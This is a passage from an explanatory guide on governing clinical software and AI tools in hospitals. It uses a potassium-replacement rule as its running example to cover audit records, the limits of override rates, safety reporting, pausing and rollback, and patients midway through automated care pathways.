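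They report that less than 20 percent of the effort went into prompts and model development, and more than 80 percent into deploying the agent, in particular connecting the data, validating the model, making the project pay for itself, managing drift and organising oversight. These shares come from one project and may differ elsewhere. If they are typical, even a coding agent that did all the development would save less than a fifth of the work. A hospital that budgets only for writing the software will have no staff to monitor it.

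### What monitoring has to record

For later investigations, *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the system and its version, the relevant inputs and output and, where the output materially affects care, how the clinician interpreted it. Monitoring also needs the patient's outcome. For the potassium rule, one record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to find out |
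|---|---|---|
| Version | The hash of the rule and of its list of dialysis codes | Which other patients had the same version |
| Inputs | Potassium 3.1 mmol/L, measured 11 days ago; no dialysis code found | Whether the software had the right facts |
| Output | "Potassium replacement" | Whether the rule worked as intended |
| Response | The doctor accepted the suggestion after four seconds | Whether anyone is likely to have checked it |
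| Outcome | Potassium 6.1 mmol/L the next day | Whether the patient may have come to harm |

As in silent mode, the hospital also needs records of patients for whom the rule made no suggestion. For software that uses a language model, the recorded version has to include the model and the prompt. Hyperscribe can log both for every stage, but only if someone has switched on audit logging.

### Why override rates mislead

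Hospitals often monitor alerts by counting how many of them clinicians override, because the record system already collects this figure. Suppose the potassium rule makes 1,000 suggestions a month, of which 20 are wrong. Doctors catch 90 percent of the wrong ones, so they override 18 and carry out 2. After an update, 60 suggestions a month are wrong, but doctors have come to trust the rule and catch only 30 percent of them. They still override 18, so the override rate stays at 1.8 percent even though the number of wrong suggestions they carry out has risen from 2 to 42.

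Participants in the MHRA workshop expected clinicians to review an AI tool's summaries less thoroughly as they became familiar with it. They suggested watching for shorter review times and fewer comments, but cautioned that both can have other causes. For example, a doctor may spend only four seconds on a suggestion out of carelessness, or because they had just looked up the patient's potassium.

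A high override rate is hard to interpret too, because clinicians sometimes override correct alerts. A doctor who has already ordered potassium will dismiss a correct suggestion to order it, and nurses at the Mayo Clinic overrode an isolation alert whose logic was sound. The rate also leaves out every patient for whom an alert should have appeared but didn't.

It is more informative to have a pharmacist check a random sample of accepted suggestions, overridden suggestions and patients with no suggestion. In the example, 100 accepted suggestions from the month after the update would contain about four wrong ones, and a pharmacist who could recognise the errors would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

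### Faults that safety reports miss

Hospitals have systems for reporting accidents and near misses, but these often miss faults in AI tools. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, explain why. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but most never see the software that influenced their care. Staff may not know that a tool they use contains AI, and frequent updates can change its risks without staff noticing. They may then report the accident as an ordinary human error, or not report it at all.

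A nurse who reports that a patient received too much potassium will probably describe it as a prescribing error. Ten such reports from different wards may look unrelated, even if the same line of code caused all ten errors.

National reporting has a similar gap. Babic and colleagues, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, reviewed 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's adverse event database. They found the system inadequate for judging the devices' safety, partly because a gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event and so nobody has to report it. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to change its reporting system to capture such problems, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

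Duke Health, the hospital group where Economou works, has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When a report carries the flag, a clinician who specialises in AI joins the investigation, together with the tool's clinical owner and model owner. Duke also keeps a separate list of concerns that do not count as safety events, and tracks trends on a dashboard. The design is sensible and adds little work for the person reporting, but Joyce and colleagues do not report how many faults it has caught.

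The flag would also probably miss the potassium rule, because that rule may not count as AI. A hospital could avoid this by having the reporting system automatically attach the name and version of every rule that ran for the patient that day.

### Who can switch the software off

Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan the oversight of a tool before it goes live. Each tool should have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, and a separate team should oversee them. The plan should set the safety limits that trigger action, describe how staff will pause the tool, and name the person who makes the final decision. When an owner changes jobs, the hospital has to appoint a new one.

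The owners may be reluctant to stop something they built or promoted. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* therefore proposes that at least one named person or body outside the team, such as a clinical safety office, be able to trigger a review. It also proposes that approvals lapse unless the hospital renews them at set intervals, which would force someone to recheck old rules that nobody complains about.

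A fault can appear overnight, when the committee is unavailable, so it makes sense to let more people stop software than release it. A senior nurse or pharmacist on duty could suspend the potassium rule at once, but only the people who signed it off could restart it. If a rule only makes suggestions, pausing it needlessly does little harm. Switching off a sepsis alarm is riskier because the ward may have come to depend on it, so whoever does it needs a substitute, such as extra checks by nurses. Joyce and colleagues ask hospitals to prepare that substitute in advance.

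Some pauses can be automatic. *ClinGuard* (2026) describes a system that monitors outcomes and downgrades the software when certain triggers are met. For example, if too many patients have high potassium results, a hospital's software that orders potassium could go back to only suggesting it. Such a trigger depends on reliable monitoring and will not fire if the monitor has stopped running.

### Restoring an earlier version

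To go back to an earlier version, a hospital needs an exact copy of it, including the drug lists, settings and prompts it used. ClinGuard keeps these in a registry with a log of changes and a way to restore each version. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted change control plans to specify when a maker will return to an earlier version, how it will retire old versions and how it will inform users.

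An earlier version of the software may no longer suit the hospital. If the laboratory has changed its units since that version was in use, the old potassium rule will be wrong for current results. Going back may also restore a fault that a later version corrected, such as the missing dialysis code. If the software depends on an outside company's language model, the company may have withdrawn the old model. The hospital should run the earlier version on its current test patients before relying on it, and if possible suspend the software until then.

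The workshop participants noted that returning to paper or to a process without AI may be unrealistic once staffing and routines have changed. To find out whether it could still work without the software, a hospital can practise for a few hours on a quiet day, with extra staff present.

### Patients midway through a pathway

Software that guides patients over days or weeks is harder to stop than a rule that makes a single suggestion. Suppose the potassium software also orders a repeat blood test 24 hours after each treatment. If the hospital stops it at noon, patients who received potassium that morning may never have the second test, and nobody will notice if their potassium rises too high.

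Before stopping the software, or right after in an emergency, staff need a list of every patient with an unfinished step. A named clinician on each ward should then take over those steps by hand. The hospital can produce this list only if the software stores each patient's place in the pathway somewhere staff can still read when the software is off.

If a software update restarts a care pathway from the beginning, a patient who has already had two of three doses could receive three more. It is often safest to let current patients finish on the version they started with and use the new one only for new patients. If the old version is dangerous, clinicians have to move each patient to the new one individually and check which steps are already complete.

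The hospital must also identify patients whom the faulty version may have affected. It can use the stored records to find those who received a suggestion from that version, and run the corrected version on the same inputs to find those who should have received one but did not. Clinicians can then review both groups, starting with patients who may still need treatment.
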